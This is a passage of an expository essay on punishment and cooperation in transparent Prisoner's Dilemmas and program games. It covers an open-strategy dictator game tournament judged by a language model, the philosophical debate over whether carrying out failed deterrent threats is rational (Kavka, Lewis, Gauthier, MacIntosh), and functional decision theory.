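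Bad customs may last longer among real people than in the prison because punishment can be aimed at individuals. One commenter's example is honour killing, in which parents kill their own child partly because they expect others to punish them if they don't. Another quotes Scott Alexander's description of an imaginary country where everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day and help to kill anyone who disobeys or fails to enforce the rules. Two rebels in such a country could not just wait for conditions to improve. They would need to know that many others were ready to join them, and asking people whether they would join is also an offence.

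Results for the transparent Prisoner's Dilemma are more hopeful. Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations in which programs with higher payoffs become more common, starting from random mixtures of their eight programs. With full transparency, every population ended up cooperating, although mutual defection was also an equilibrium. The same happened with two other sets of programs. With a set of ten, 97.5 percent of populations reached full cooperation, and with the original eight under the alternative assumption about proof lengths, 95.9 percent did. But these programs could only withhold cooperation, so no equilibrium gave anyone less than 0. The simulations don't show what would happen if the programs could also give up some of their own payoff to harm one another.

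## Punishing how someone treats third parties

DUPOC and FairBot respond only to how an opponent treats them. This deters defectors, but once the defectors are gone, it gives neither program an advantage over CooperateBot. In most of the populations that Duclaux and colleagues simulated, DUPOC ended up alongside CooperateBot and a program they call TitForTatBot. All three cooperate with one another and get 2 in every match, so CooperateBot can become more common by chance.

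Suppose that a share *x* of the population uses CooperateBot and the rest use DUPOC. A newcomer with DefectBot gets 3 from each CooperateBot and 0 from each DUPOC, for an average of 3*x*, while everyone else gets about 2. DefectBot therefore does better than the other programs again once *x* exceeds two thirds.

Players could close this gap by making unconditional cooperation unprofitable, so that it doesn't spread, or by making it unprofitable to exploit unconditional cooperators, so that their spread does no harm. Both are forms of second-order punishment, which means punishing someone for how he treats third parties rather than how he treats the punisher.

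### A tournament of written strategies

*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) tests these two responses against each other. In a dictator game, one player divides a sum of money and the other has to accept the result. Here, the dictator either shares the money equally or takes all of it. Each player's strategy is a short document in plain English that every other player can read. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads both players' documents and applies the dictator's to choose between sharing and taking everything.

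Glass used prose because programs have been bad at analysing one another's code. In a 2013 tournament where programs could read their opponents' code, the top three entries ignored it and moved at random.

The sum is 60, and a player who receives *v* values it at ln(1 + *v*). Receiving 30 is worth 3.43, and receiving 60 is worth only 4.11. When the dictator shares equally, the dictator loses 0.68 and the recipient gains 3.43. Glass calls the ratio of the gain to the loss the exchange rate. Here it is 5.07, so receiving one share makes up for giving about five.

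Each pair plays twice, once in each role, which turns the encounter into a Prisoner's Dilemma. Both get 6.87 if both share and 4.11 if both take. If only one shares, she gets 3.43 and the other gets 7.55. Ann and Ben's game has the same structure, with an exchange rate of 3.

Nine strategies each played all nine, including a copy of themselves.

| Strategy | When it shares | Takes from | Shares given | Shares received | Score |
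|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror | If the recipient would share with Mirror | Selfish | 8 | 8 | 59.06 |
| Cooperation coalition | If the recipient is cooperative but not "overly generous" | All except Mirror, Conditional cooperator and its own copy | 3 | 7 | 59.01 |
| Chivalry | If the recipient would share with someone who always shares | Cooperation coalition, Conditional cooperator, Intelligence, Selfish | 5 | 7 | 57.65 |
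| Conditional cooperator | If the recipient reciprocates cooperation | Generous, Selfish | 7 | 7 | 56.30 |
| Anti-exploiter | If the recipient seems cooperative or kind | Selfish | 8 | 7 | 55.62 |
| Universalizability | If copies of the recipient would share with each other | Selfish | 8 | 7 | 55.62 |
| Intelligence | If the recipient's decisions depend on the other player in a non-trivial way | Generous, Selfish | 7 | 6 | 52.86 |
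| Generous | Always | Nobody | 9 | 5 | 48.08 |
| Selfish | Never | All | 0 | 1 | 40.43 |

A strategy that neither gave nor received any shares would score nine times 4.11, or 37.00. Each share given subtracts 0.68 from this and each share received adds 3.43. Selfish came last because only Generous shared with it. Each of the bottom six strategies, but none of the top three, has a rival that does at least as well against every opponent and better against at least one.

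Mirror beat Cooperation coalition by only 0.05. The coalition saved 3.38 by giving five fewer shares than Mirror, but lost 3.43 because Chivalry would not share with it. If Chivalry had not entered, the coalition would have won by 2.03, with Conditional cooperator second. With only nine documents, totalling about five hundred words, the ranking depends heavily on which ones took part. The paper is a single-author preprint, and nobody seems to have repeated the tournament with a different set of strategies.

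The choice of judge also matters, though less. When GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 judged the same matches, they agreed with the original judge on 79 and 78 of the 81 decisions, respectively. The disputed decisions included how Chivalry and Conditional cooperator should treat each other. If Chivalry had shared, Conditional cooperator would have scored 59.73 and won.

The judge also has to decide what Mirror does when it meets its own copy, because the documents don't specify it. Mirror's rule allows both copies to share or both to take. Two FairBots cooperate because of Löb's theorem, but no theorem applies to two Mirrors. The model chose sharing because it interpreted Mirror as a cooperative strategy, which is probably the intended reading.

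### Punishing generosity towards defectors

The cooperation coalition takes from selfish players and from anyone who shares with them. Glass proves that this makes unconditional cooperation a losing strategy even if no defectors remain. Suppose some conditional cooperators share with each other, with the coalition and with Generous, and the coalition shares with them.

1. Generous shares with everyone, so it gives at least as many shares as any conditional cooperator.
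2. The coalition shares with the conditional cooperators but takes from Generous, so Generous receives at least one share fewer than they do.
3. Generous therefore scores at least 3.43 less than each of them.

Step 2 assumes that nobody else makes up the difference by sharing with Generous and taking from the conditional cooperators. With Ann and Ben's payoffs, if a share *y* of the population follows the coalition's rule and everyone else cooperates with CooperateBot, CooperateBot's expected payoff is 2 − 3*y*. A conditional cooperator still gets 2, so CooperateBot does worse even if only a few agents follow the rule.

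The proof also requires that taking from overly generous players not count as exploitation, but Glass's definitions leave out this exception. He defines an exploiter as someone who takes from a player who shares with them, and a subsidiser as someone who shares with an exploiter. Taken literally, these definitions make the coalition an exploiter, because it takes from Generous. The conditional cooperators who share with the coalition are then subsidisers, so the coalition ought to take from them as well.

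Theories of reputation include a similar exception. Glass compares his results with the "leading eight", social norms that Ohtsuki and Iwasa identified in 2006 as able to sustain cooperation even when people make mistakes. Under these norms, a person who refuses to help someone in bad standing keeps his own good standing.

The coalition gains 0.68 whenever it takes from Generous, so this is not costly punishment, and the coalition doesn't need the resolve that Ann would need to punish Ben. But the gain also makes its motive hard to distinguish from greed, since a player who only wanted the money would take from Generous too. The coalition's rule also applies to some players who don't help defectors. In the tournament it took from Anti-exploiter, Universalizability and Intelligence, although all three refused to share with Selfish.

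PrudentBot is the nearest equivalent among programs, because it cooperates only with opponents that defect against DefectBot. Barasz and colleagues defend its exploitation of CooperateBot without appealing to deterrence. They imagine someone with a cold who can stay at home or go out and infect her friends. The virus could mutate and make her much sicker, but it almost certainly won't, so in the game it counts as cooperating with her unconditionally. Nobody would think she should repay it by going out. The argument is reasonable for a virus, but they concede that the game would no longer be a Prisoner's Dilemma if she cared about the virus as she cares about her friends. The example therefore doesn't show that people should exploit a generous person whose welfare matters to them.

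How an opponent treats DefectBot is not enough information to decide whether to cooperate with that opponent. Duclaux and colleagues include a program called DBot, which defects against any program that would cooperate with DefectBot and cooperates with the rest. DefectBot defects against itself, so DBot cooperates with it and gets −1. DBot also defects against its own copy, because the copy would cooperate with DefectBot. PrudentBot avoids both problems because it also requires proof that the opponent will cooperate with PrudentBot.

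### Protecting unconditional cooperators

Chivalry treats each player as that player would treat someone who always shares. It does nothing to discourage unconditional cooperation, but it makes exploiting unconditional cooperators expensive. Suppose there are *N* unconditional cooperators and *P* players who follow Chivalry's rule. Someone who takes from all the unconditional cooperators saves 0.68*N* and loses 3.43*P*, so exploitation pays only if

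*N* > 5.07*P*.

One protector can deter an agent from exploiting five unconditional cooperators, but not six. In Ann and Ben's game, one protector could deter the exploitation of only two. With three, the exploiter would break even.

The tournament had one player of each kind. Conditional cooperator saved 0.68 by taking from Generous, but lost 3.43 because Chivalry then took from it. If it had shared with Generous and nothing else had changed, it would have tied with Mirror for first place.

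Writers on program games had already thought of this rule, under the name JusticeBot. It is the program that Duclaux and colleagues call TitForTatBot.

```
JusticeBot(opponent):
    if opponent would cooperate with CooperateBot: cooperate
    otherwise: defect
```

Two JusticeBots cooperate without needing Löb's theorem. Each checks only how the other would treat CooperateBot, which always cooperates, so the reasoning isn't circular.

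However, JusticeBot never checks how its opponent will treat JusticeBot. Another of the eight programs, OBot, cooperates with CooperateBot and defects against all the others. It passes JusticeBot's test and then defects, so it gets 3 and JusticeBot gets −1. Duclaux and colleagues note that OBot can therefore invade a population of JusticeBots, whereas no program in their set can do better against a population of DUPOCs than DUPOC itself does.

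Chivalry must have the same weakness. It would share with a player whose document read "share only with those who always share", and that player would take from it in return. Nobody entered such a document, so Chivalry's third place may overstate its strength.

A programmer could write a program that tests one level deeper, cooperating with programs that would cooperate with JusticeBot. An exploiter could defeat this deeper program too, by cooperating with JusticeBot and defecting against the deeper program. But the exploiter would have to know how deep the test went, which is difficult if the program chooses the depth at random.

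Barasz and colleagues describe a similar program, JustBot, which cooperates if it can prove that the opponent cooperates with FairBot. JustBot and FairBot behave identically, so a program that responds only to what it can prove about its opponent's behaviour cannot cooperate with one and defect against the other. But a program that compares texts could recognise FairBot's code, cooperate with it, and defect against everything else, including JustBot.

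### Why the two rules punish each other

Cooperation coalition and Chivalry both share with Mirror and take from Selfish, but Chivalry shares with Generous while the coalition takes from it. Chivalry therefore takes from the coalition. The coalition takes from Chivalry because Chivalry is too indulgent towards Generous, and because the coalition's document defines anyone who would not share with it as selfish. Each gets 4.11 from their encounter, 40 percent less than the 6.87 each could have had.

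They gain very little in return. Glass modelled populations in which strategies with higher payoffs become more common, starting from 2,000 random mixtures. About 80 percent of the populations ended with equal shares of Mirror, the coalition and Conditional cooperator, and almost no unconditional cooperators. The other 20 percent ended with Mirror, Chivalry, Anti-exploiter, Universalizability and Generous, and almost no coalition players. Nearly everyone shared in both cases, and total welfare differed by only 0.3 percent.

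The population that protects Generous is stable only if the exchange rate is above 4. When its five strategies are equally common, a coalition player who joins the population saves 0.68 on each of the four strategies he takes from, or 2.71 in all, and loses 3.43 because Chivalry takes from him. At Ann and Ben's exchange rate of 3, he would save more than he lost, and the coalition would spread.

Glass also considered what altruists should submit if they care only about total welfare. He assumed that they all choose the same strategy and that the other players then adjust to it. Generous came eighth out of nine, ahead of only Selfish, whether altruists made up 5 or 50 percent of the players. It did badly because it did nothing to deter self-interested players from adopting strategies that exploited it. Cooperation coalition, Chivalry and Mirror were almost equally good. An altruist in this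 game therefore has reason to punish, but hardly any reason to prefer one of the two rules to the other.

The dispute is so expensive partly because a dictator can only give half the money or nothing. Glass estimates that the loss would be less than a tenth as large if dictators could show disapproval by giving a little less than half.

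## Whether it is rational to carry out a threat that has failed

Suppose Ann warned Ben that she would punish him if he defected. She then cooperated, but he defected anyway. Her payoff is now −1, and punishing him would reduce it to −2. They will never meet again, nobody else will hear what she does, and she cares only about her own payoff.

The obvious answer is that she should let him go. But if Ben could predict that she would, her warning could not have deterred him. Philosophers argued about this problem in the last decades of the Cold War, usually with nuclear weapons in mind. Gregory Kavka's *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978) imagines a nation that can reliably prevent a nuclear attack only by really intending to retaliate, because its rival would probably discover a bluff through leaks or spies. If the attack came anyway, retaliating would kill many millions of innocent people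 and might destroy the human race. The paradox of deterrence is that the nation has a strong reason to form the intention but a conclusive reason not to carry it out.

### When the intention is worth forming

Ann faces the same paradox only if the intention to punish is worth having in the first place. Suppose she is going to cooperate in any case. Let *p* be the probability that Ben defects if she has no intention of punishing him, and *q* the probability that he defects if she does intend it. Without the intention she expects 2(1 − *p*) − *p*, or 2 − 3*p*. With it, each defection leaves her at −2 instead of −1, so she expects 2(1 − *q*) − 2*q*, or 2 − 4*q*. The intention is therefore worth forming if

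*q* < ¾*p*.

The intention to retaliate benefits her only if it cuts her chance of being exploited to less than three quarters of what it would otherwise be. If Ben would otherwise defect 80 percent of the time, the intention must bring this below 60 percent. Bringing it down to 20 percent raises her expected payoff from −0.4 to 1.2, even though she will sometimes have to punish him without gaining anything by it. If she moves first and could guarantee herself a payoff of 0 by defecting, *q*, the chance that Ben defects despite her intention, must also be below one half. Otherwise she would do better not to cooperate.

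A successful bluff would be better still, because it would deter Ben without exposing Ann to the harm that punishing him would do to her. David Lewis (1984), in *Devil's Bargains and the Real World*, points out that there is no paradox if Ann could pretend successfully, make the punishment automatic, frighten Ben with the prospect of uncontrolled rage, or leave him guessing. There is also no paradox if punishing him would do some good, for example by protecting her reputation. Kavka thinks bluffing is usually promising, so he expects few real cases of the paradox. In a transparent game, however, Ben can see through a bluff, so Ann has to mean what she threatens.

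### Gauthier's argument from the intention to the act

In 1984 David Gauthier, who had introduced constrained maximizers, argued that someone in Ann's position should punish. MacIntosh (1991), in *Retaliation Rationalized*, reconstructs his reasoning in several versions. Applied to Ann, the core of it is this:

1. Ann expects to do better if she forms the intention to punish Ben, so it is rational for her to form it.
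2. Nobody can rationally intend an act that she expects to be irrational when the time comes.
3. It is therefore rational for Ann to punish Ben if he defects.

The argument relies on constrained maximization as a theory of what makes an act rational. On the usual view, an act is rational if no alternative open to the agent at that moment would serve her ends better. Gauthier applied this test to dispositions and intentions instead. Ann should adopt the disposition that she expects to serve her ends best, and an act is then rational if it expresses that disposition, even if some other act would serve her ends better. He defended both cooperation between constrained maximizers and retaliation in this way. Ann may reconsider if her circumstances turn out quite different from what she expected. But she allowed for Ben's defection when she formed the intention to retaliate, so it does not justify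 reconsidering.

MacIntosh observes that it looks like wishful thinking to argue that punishing is rational because it would be useful to Ann if it were. Nobody could show that a bridge is safe by pointing out how convenient that would be. He considers the reply that rationality differs from safety, because rational acts may be rational only because they serve the agent's ends. But the usefulness of deterring Ben still doesn't show that punishing him is rational. Ann's intention to punish has to be likely to cause the punishment if it is to deter him, and an intention can cause an irrational act as easily as a rational one.

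The argument can also be reversed. If punishing Ben would be irrational, and nobody rationally intends an irrational act, then Ann cannot rationally intend to punish him. These three claims cannot all be true: that it is rational for Ann to form the intention, that it would be irrational to carry it out, and that nobody can rationally intend what she expects to be irrational. Gauthier's critics disagree about which is false.

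### Right intentions to do wrong acts

Kavka is mainly concerned with a moral version of the problem. Most people accept that it is wrong to form an intention to do what one knows to be wrong, and he finds this principle, at least implicitly, in Aquinas, Kant and Bentham. A man who tries to commit murder, and fails only because his victim has a heart attack first, seems as bad as a murderer. The same goes for conditional intentions, since a man who resolves to kill his neighbour at the next insult is not much better just because the insult never comes.

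Kavka argues that deterrence is an exception to the principle that it is wrong to intend what it would be wrong to do. An intention's only important effect is usually the act it leads to, so it makes sense to judge the two alike. But an intention to retaliate also affects what other people do, and if it deters them, nobody has to carry it out. Someone can therefore want to have the intention without wanting to retaliate. Kavka assumes that when enormous harm is at stake and people would otherwise suffer serious injustice, one should do whatever has the best expected consequences. Given that assumption, it can be right to form an intention that it would be wrong to carry out.

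Kavka also thinks that if Ann were fully rational and good, she could not form the intention to punish Ben, even though she would benefit from having it. She could swear to herself that she would retaliate, but that would only be trying to intend it. To intend an act rationally, she must be disposed to do it because of her view of the reasons for doing it, and she sees conclusive reasons not to retaliate. To form the intention, she would first have to become less rational or less good, whereas a vengeful person could form it easily.

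Lewis goes further and says that it can be rational to commit oneself to irrational behaviour. Gauthier had claimed that anyone who accepts a policy of deterrence cannot consistently reject the acts it requires. Lewis disagrees, because forming an intention today and retaliating tomorrow are different acts and can deserve different verdicts. In the example above, forming the intention raised Ann's expected payoff from −0.4 to 1.2, while punishing Ben would lower her actual payoff from −1 to −2. Lewis admits that, unfortunately, Ann should form the intention even though it may cause her to punish Ben, which she should not do.

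Lewis also asks what we should think of people such as the officers who stand ready to launch the missiles. They formed the intention to retaliate in order to protect their country, but they are now prepared to do terrible harm when it would achieve nothing except vengeance, so he calls them vengeful. He doesn't despise them for this alone, because he thinks vengefulness is inseparable from love of one's country and solidarity with its people. He objects that their revenge would fall mainly on people who had no say in the attack. He calls such officers a mixture of good and evil, and sees no need for a single verdict on the whole person. He also thinks the paradox has nothing to do with actual American policy, and calls the supposed nuclear case "completely bogus".

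Lewis is surely right that a good reason for forming an intention need not be a good reason for acting on it. But this distinction doesn't explain how Ann comes to have the intention. If she knows now that she will have no reason to punish Ben later, she and Ben both have grounds to predict that she won't. For her to form the intention, something must dispose her to punish him even without a reason.

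### Changing one's mind after the defection

In 1986 Mark Vorobej raised an objection that accepts Gauthier's standard of rationality, and MacIntosh sets it out and defends it. By that standard, an act is rational if it expresses the disposition that is most advantageous to have. Before Ben moves, Ann does better if she is disposed to punish him. Once he has defected, this disposition can only leave her worse off by 1, so she does better if she is disposed to let him go. Letting him go is then the rational act even by Gauthier's standard. And if nobody can rationally intend an irrational act, she could not rationally have intended to punish him in the first place.

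Gauthier's answer was that Ann already took a possible defection into account when she chose her disposition, so recalculating now would count it twice. MacIntosh disagrees because the calculation has changed. When Ann formed the intention, she could weigh the chance of deterring Ben against what she would lose by punishing him. After the defection, only the loss remains. Gauthier could also say that Ann should become the sort of person who stands by her dispositions without recalculating. But once Ben has defected, she can reconsider whether to remain that sort of person, and remaining so would no longer benefit her.

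Perhaps Ann could acquire a disposition to punish defection that she cannot shed. That might well deter Ben, and acquiring it could be rational. But it is doubtful that she would then be choosing to punish him. MacIntosh compares her to someone who puts a slow poison with no antidote in another person's soup and repents after the victim has eaten it. The poisoner killed freely and deliberately, but made that choice before the meal. Similarly, Ann would be responsible for the punishment because she chose to acquire the disposition, not because she decided to punish Ben after he defected.

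Players in a program game are in this position. If Ann submits a program that punishes deviations, it will punish them without any further decision from her. She only has to decide whether to submit the program, and she can use the three-quarters condition to do that. Vorobej's objection matters for agents who can still change their minds.

### Whether a rational person can intend it at all

Kroon (1996), in *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality*, accepts that retaliating after a failed threat would be irrational. Like Lewis, he thinks a rational person could still intend to do it, and he tries to explain how. He first addresses the argument that rational people are by definition disposed to act rationally, so they cannot be disposed to do something irrational if attacked. Kroon replies that a disposition need not hold in every possible circumstance. A glass is fragile even if it would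 survive a fall in some strange conditions, and a person can be perfectly rational now even though Alzheimer's disease would make her irrational.

A person can also have good reasons for arranging to be irrational later. Kroon imagines a woman called Smith who would become psychotic if someone harmed her in a certain way, with disastrous results for that person. Her enemies know this and leave her alone. She could have treatment to remove the tendency, but she sensibly declines. Smith expects to become psychotic if her enemies strike, but she doesn't intend to, so her case doesn't show that Ann could intend to punish Ben.

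The argument that Kroon takes most seriously concerns how people form conditional intentions. To decide what she will do if Ben defects, Ann has to imagine that he has defected and choose on the basis of what she cares about now. She sees that punishing him would only harm her, so she chooses not to. Kroon objects that this leaves out emotion. When Ann imagines being betrayed after all she has done to show Ben how much it matters to her, she becomes angry and chooses to punish him, even though she knows it would be against her interests. This choice comes from her own commitments and feelings, so she can recognise it as her own, whereas Smith could not recognise her psychosis as hers. Ben is deterred because he knows that people react this way. Seeing this, Ann can rationally keep the means of punishment close at hand and avoid rules that would delay its use.

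This is a believable account of how people make sincere threats. But Kroon adds that if the attack came, a truly rational agent would decide against retaliating. If Ben can predict that Ann would remain truly rational, he has nothing to fear. Kroon's kind of deterrence therefore works only if both sides believe that anger could overcome someone who had been rational until then. He also concedes that imagined anger may be a poor guide to real behaviour, particularly when the victim would be a friend or ally. He thinks this is why American threats to avenge a nuclear attack on Western Europe were never fully credible. His argument may show that Ann can rationally threaten Ben, but it gives her no reason to carry out the threat once it has failed.

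### Keeping promises and dropping failed threats

In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) gives up his earlier defence of retaliation but still defends keeping promises. He returns to Hume's farmers, but now the farmer whose corn ripens first is about to sell up and retire to Florida, so he has no future dealings with his neighbour to protect. The neighbour will help him only in return for a sincere assurance of help, and the farmer is a poor liar. He would do best to give a sincere assurance and then break it, but he cannot plan to do this, because an assurance he plans to break is not sincere. The best plan he can choose is to promise his help and then give it.

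Gauthier concludes that it is rational to honour a commitment if doing so leaves one better off than making no commitment would have, even if a different commitment would have been better still. Suppose a buyer offers $100 for something that is worth that much to him, and later realises that the owner would have taken $50. He should still pay, because owners would be foolish to trust rational buyers if such buyers refused to pay whenever they discovered that they had offered too much. But someone who promises to meet an acquaintance, forgetting that he needs the time to prepare for a vital interview, would have done better to promise nothing. Gauthier thinks it is rational for him to break his promise if missing the meeting would cause only a minor inconvenience.

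The same test distinguishes Ann's promises from her threats. In the first case, Ben moves before Ann and will cooperate only if she sincerely promises to cooperate in return. She promises, and he cooperates. In the second case, Ann cooperated and Ben defected despite her warning, so her threat has failed. The table gives her payoff in each case.

| | Promise to return cooperation | Threat to punish defection |
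|---|---|---|
| Ann carries it out | 2 | −2 |
| Ann goes back on it | 3 | −1 |
| Ann never made it | 0 | −1 |

Carrying out either commitment leaves Ann 1 worse off than breaking it. But keeping the promise still leaves her 2 better off than if she had never made it, because without it both players would have defected. Carrying out the threat leaves her 1 worse off than if she had never made it, because Ben would have defected anyway. On Gauthier's new theory, she should therefore keep the promise but not carry out the threat. Gauthier still believes that nobody can rationally intend what she expects to be irrational, so it follows that Ann could not sincerely have threatened Ben.

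Gauthier explains the difference between promises and threats by what each person has learned. Someone who has to keep a promise has usually already got what she wanted from making it, while someone who has to carry out a threat knows that it failed and that making it was not to her advantage, however sensible it seemed. In 1984 Gauthier thought she should stand by her original calculation as long as it was correct given what she knew when she made the threat. He now thinks this would mean ignoring what she has learned since.

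Kavka's toxin puzzle helps show how far Gauthier still was from the usual view. A wealthy scholar will pay someone a million dollars at midnight if, at that moment, she intends to drink a toxin the next morning. The toxin would make her ill for a day, and she keeps the money whether or not she drinks it. Kavka thinks drinking it could not be rational, since by morning it can only make her ill. Gauthier thinks she should drink it, because a day's illness with a million dollars is better than neither. He points out that it would be worth spending the night tied to a couch, with a tube ready to pour the toxin into her mouth, if that were the only way to convince the scholar. Simply deciding to drink would be less unpleasant. The comparison shows that she has reason to make sure beforehand that she will drink, but Kavka can accept this and still deny that she has any reason to drink if she wakes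 up untied with the money already in her account.

Gauthier's new test also rules out some useful promises. In one of his examples, exchanging help with a neighbour has an 80 percent chance of being worth 8 to a farmer and a 20 percent chance of being worth nothing. Without any help, the farmer gets 5. An unconditional promise to return help is worth 6.4 to him on average, so it seems worth making. But if he is unlucky, keeping the promise leaves him worse off than if he had never made it, and the test permits him to break it. The neighbour gets 10 if his help is returned, 0 if it isn't, and 9 if he never helps. He can foresee that the farmer will return his help only 80 percent of the time, so helping is worth only 8 to him. He therefore doesn't help, and both do worse on average than if the farmer were certain to keep his promise.

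To avoid such results, Gauthier allows people to assess a whole policy instead of a single promise or threat, as functional decision theory later did in a different way. For example, a firm may have a policy of retaliating whenever a competitor cuts prices. Retaliating can be rational even when it loses money, if the firm is still better off than it would have been without the policy. Suppose Ann deals with many people like Ben, all of whom would exploit her if she never threatened anyone. She gains 3 from each threat that works and loses 1 on each threat she has to carry out. She gains overall if more than a quarter of her threats work, which is the three-quarters condition again with *p* equal to 1.

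Gauthier calls a threat apocalyptic if the loss from carrying it out would be greater than anything the whole policy behind it could gain. He holds that no rational person could sincerely make such a threat, so his policies still cannot include suicidal nuclear retaliation, the case that had started the debate. He also suspects that fully rational people might have a policy of resisting threats, which would make it pointless to threaten them.

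The appeal to policies doesn't help Ann if she faces Ben only once. Even if she has a policy, an objection like Vorobej's applies again. After Ben has defected, she would do better still to let him off in secret and keep threatening everyone else.

MacIntosh (2013), in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, argues that the objection also undermines the promises that Gauthier wanted to save. Once Ben has cooperated, Ann's promise has achieved its purpose, and she would now gain most by forming a new intention to defect. If she should adopt whichever intention leaves her best off, she should break the promise, and Ben can foresee this. MacIntosh calls this the reversion problem. He also questions whether promises and threats are as different as Gauthier supposes. Both require the agent to pass up an advantage available at the time, and in Ann's game that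 advantage is the same, one unit of payoff. If it is a mystery how she could rationally give up that unit to punish Ben, it should be equally mysterious how she could rationally give it up to keep her word.

He adds that refusing to make threats can be the worse gamble. With the figures used earlier, Ann's expected payoff is −0.4 if she cooperates without a threat and 1.2 if she cooperates with one. If she follows Gauthier's theory, she avoids a 20 percent chance of having to punish Ben at a loss but faces an 80 percent chance of being exploited. In the nuclear case, following the theory exposes the nation to a nearly certain catastrophe in order to avoid an unlikely one.

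### Coming to want the punishment

MacIntosh's own solution keeps the usual view that a rational person does whatever best serves her preferences at the time, but drops the assumption that those preferences must stay the same. Before Ben moves, Ann cares only about her own payoff, and she would benefit from intending to punish him if he defects. She cannot form that intention while she expects the punishment to serve none of her purposes. She should therefore come to want to punish Ben if he defects despite her threat.

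Ann's *v*, the value she places on each unit that Ben loses, starts at 0. If she raises it to one half for defectors who ignore her threats, she loses 1 unit by punishing Ben but values his loss at 1.5. She can then intend to punish him as she intends anything else she wants to do. Vorobej's objection no longer applies, because she has no reason to change *v* back after the defection. Changing it back would keep her from doing what she now most wants to do.

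MacIntosh limits the new desire to punishing people whom the threat made less likely to offend, so it is narrower than a general taste for revenge. Suppose Ann learns after the game that Ben had submitted DefectBot, which defects regardless of what it reads. Her threat could never have influenced him, so her new desire gives her no reason to punish him.

MacIntosh argues that someone can serve a preference by giving it up, because a preference is served if the thing she preferred comes about, even if she no longer prefers it by then. A man who leaves money to his family wants them to be comfortable after his death, although he will not be there to enjoy it. Similarly, Ann's original wish for a higher payoff can be a reason to replace that wish with one that makes a higher payoff more likely.

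MacIntosh is less convincing about how a person's desires would change. A hypnotist or a pill could change them, but he thinks a fully rational person would need neither. Her desires would adjust by themselves once she saw that new ones would serve the old ones better, just as her beliefs adjust to evidence. But evidence for a belief bears on whether the belief is true, while the usefulness of wanting to hurt Ben has no bearing on whether hurting him is worthwhile. MacIntosh can reply that, on a Humean view, no desire is rational or irrational in itself, so desires can be judged only by their usefulness. Even so, people who see that it would be useful to want something often fail to want it.

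Lewis had already considered implanting a desire to retaliate. He objected that if this desire did not fit with the agent's other desires, acting on it would satisfy that one desire but not serve her desires as a whole. MacIntosh therefore requires her to revise the whole set, so that once attacked she prefers retaliating to keeping everything she would lose by it. This is easy for Ann, because only one other preference is involved and *v* need only exceed one third. The change would be far more drastic for a nation that would have to prefer retaliation to the survival of millions of innocent people.

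A deeper objection is that MacIntosh changes the agent instead of justifying the act. The question was whether Ann, who cares only about her own payoff, should lower it from −1 to −2 to punish Ben. MacIntosh's theory implies that she should not, but that she should have become someone with different preferences before Ben moved, and that this changed Ann should punish him. If she failed to change in time, she has no reason to punish him now. If she did change, her reason is only that she wants to. By MacIntosh's standard, it is rational to keep a desire, however one acquired it, as long as no other desire would serve it better. Punishing Ben would therefore be just as rational if a hypnotist had given Ann the desire against her will, without meaning to deter anyone.

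MacIntosh expects critics to call such a change of aims bad faith, and he replies that theories with fixed aims contradict themselves. Suppose a pill would give Ann the intention to punish. If she must always serve her original aim, she should take the pill, because it will probably deter Ben. But if she must also never intend anything contrary to that aim, she should not take it. This is a serious problem for anyone who holds both rules, including Gauthier in 1994. It doesn't seem to affect Lewis, who never forbids the intention. He can advise Ann to take the pill, and add that if Ben defects anyway, she will be making a mistake when she punishes him.

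## Judging policies instead of acts, and telling punishment from extortion

Gauthier defended retaliation through Ann's intentions, and MacIntosh through her desires. Some decision theorists defend it more directly, by arguing that Ann should not judge the punishment only by what it causes, because Ben chose his move after predicting how she decides. On this view, a self-interested Ann can have reason to punish him even after her threat has failed, without any change in what she wants. But the same reasoning can lead her to extort money from someone who has done nothing wrong, and it is hard to say how a policy of punishment differs from a policy of extortion.

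### Three decision theories

Under causal decision theory, an agent should choose the act that would cause the best results. Under evidential decision theory, she should choose the act that she would be happiest to learn she had chosen. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, propose a third theory, under which she should treat her decision as the output of a fixed rule and choose the output that would have the best results, counting everything that depends on the rule. If someone predicted her by working through the same rule, his prediction depends on it too. They compare the agent and the predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, which must give the same answer to the same sum even though neither affects the other.

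Evidential and functional decision theory both favour cooperating with a twin who reasons identically, while causal decision theory favours defecting. The first two give different answers in the smoking lesion problem. In this imaginary world, smoking is harmless, but a lesion makes people love smoking and gives 99 percent of those who have it a fatal cancer, which only 1 percent of other people get. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent, and escaping the cancer is worth $1,000,000. Under the standard version of evidential decision theory, she should not smoke, because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. Under the other two theories, she should. The lesion is not a prediction of her reasoning, so whether she has it does not depend on her decision rule. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that she can smoke under more refined versions of evidential decision theory.

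### What each theory implies about a failed threat

Suppose Ann is going to cooperate, and Ben tries to predict whether she would punish him for defecting. His predictions are right 90 percent of the time, and he defects whenever he expects her not to punish him. He has now defected, and they will never meet again.

Under causal decision theory, Ann should let Ben off, because punishing him cannot change what he did. Evidential decision theory gives the same answer, although it favours cooperating with a twin. Ann already knows that Ben defected, so learning that she would punish him could not be better news about his move. It would mean only that she was about to lose another 1.

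Under functional decision theory, Ann has to choose the policy that would have the best results, given how it affects Ben's prediction. The table shows what she could expect from 100 such meetings.

| Ann's policy after a defection | Times Ben cooperates | Times Ben defects | Ann's payoff when he defects | Ann's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punish him | 90 | 10 | −2 | 1.6 |
| Let him off | 10 | 90 | −1 | −0.7 |

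Ann should therefore punish Ben. The same is true whenever his predictions are right more than four sevenths of the time, which is the three-quarters condition in another form. Punishing leaves her worse off by 1 in every meeting where Ben has defected, but a policy of letting him off makes those meetings nine times as common as a policy of punishing him would. If she chooses by the last column, she will sometimes have to punish Ben when doing so only makes her worse off in the situation she is in.

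This also lets her answer Vorobej's objection that she should recalculate after the defection. She can recalculate as often as she likes, because each time she is working out what her rule should tell her to do when Ben defects, and the answer is the same before and after he does.

Yudkowsky and Soares support this with an argument about binding commitments. Even a causal decision theorist would bind herself to leave the thousand dollars behind in Newcomb's problem, if she could do so before the predictor fills the boxes. In the smoking lesion problem, she would never bind herself not to smoke, because that would not protect her from cancer. So by her own standards, a predictor differs in an important way from a lesion. She would also bind herself to punish Ben if she could make that commitment before he made his prediction. A functional decision theorist acts as if she had already bound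 herself, without needing a device to enforce the commitment.

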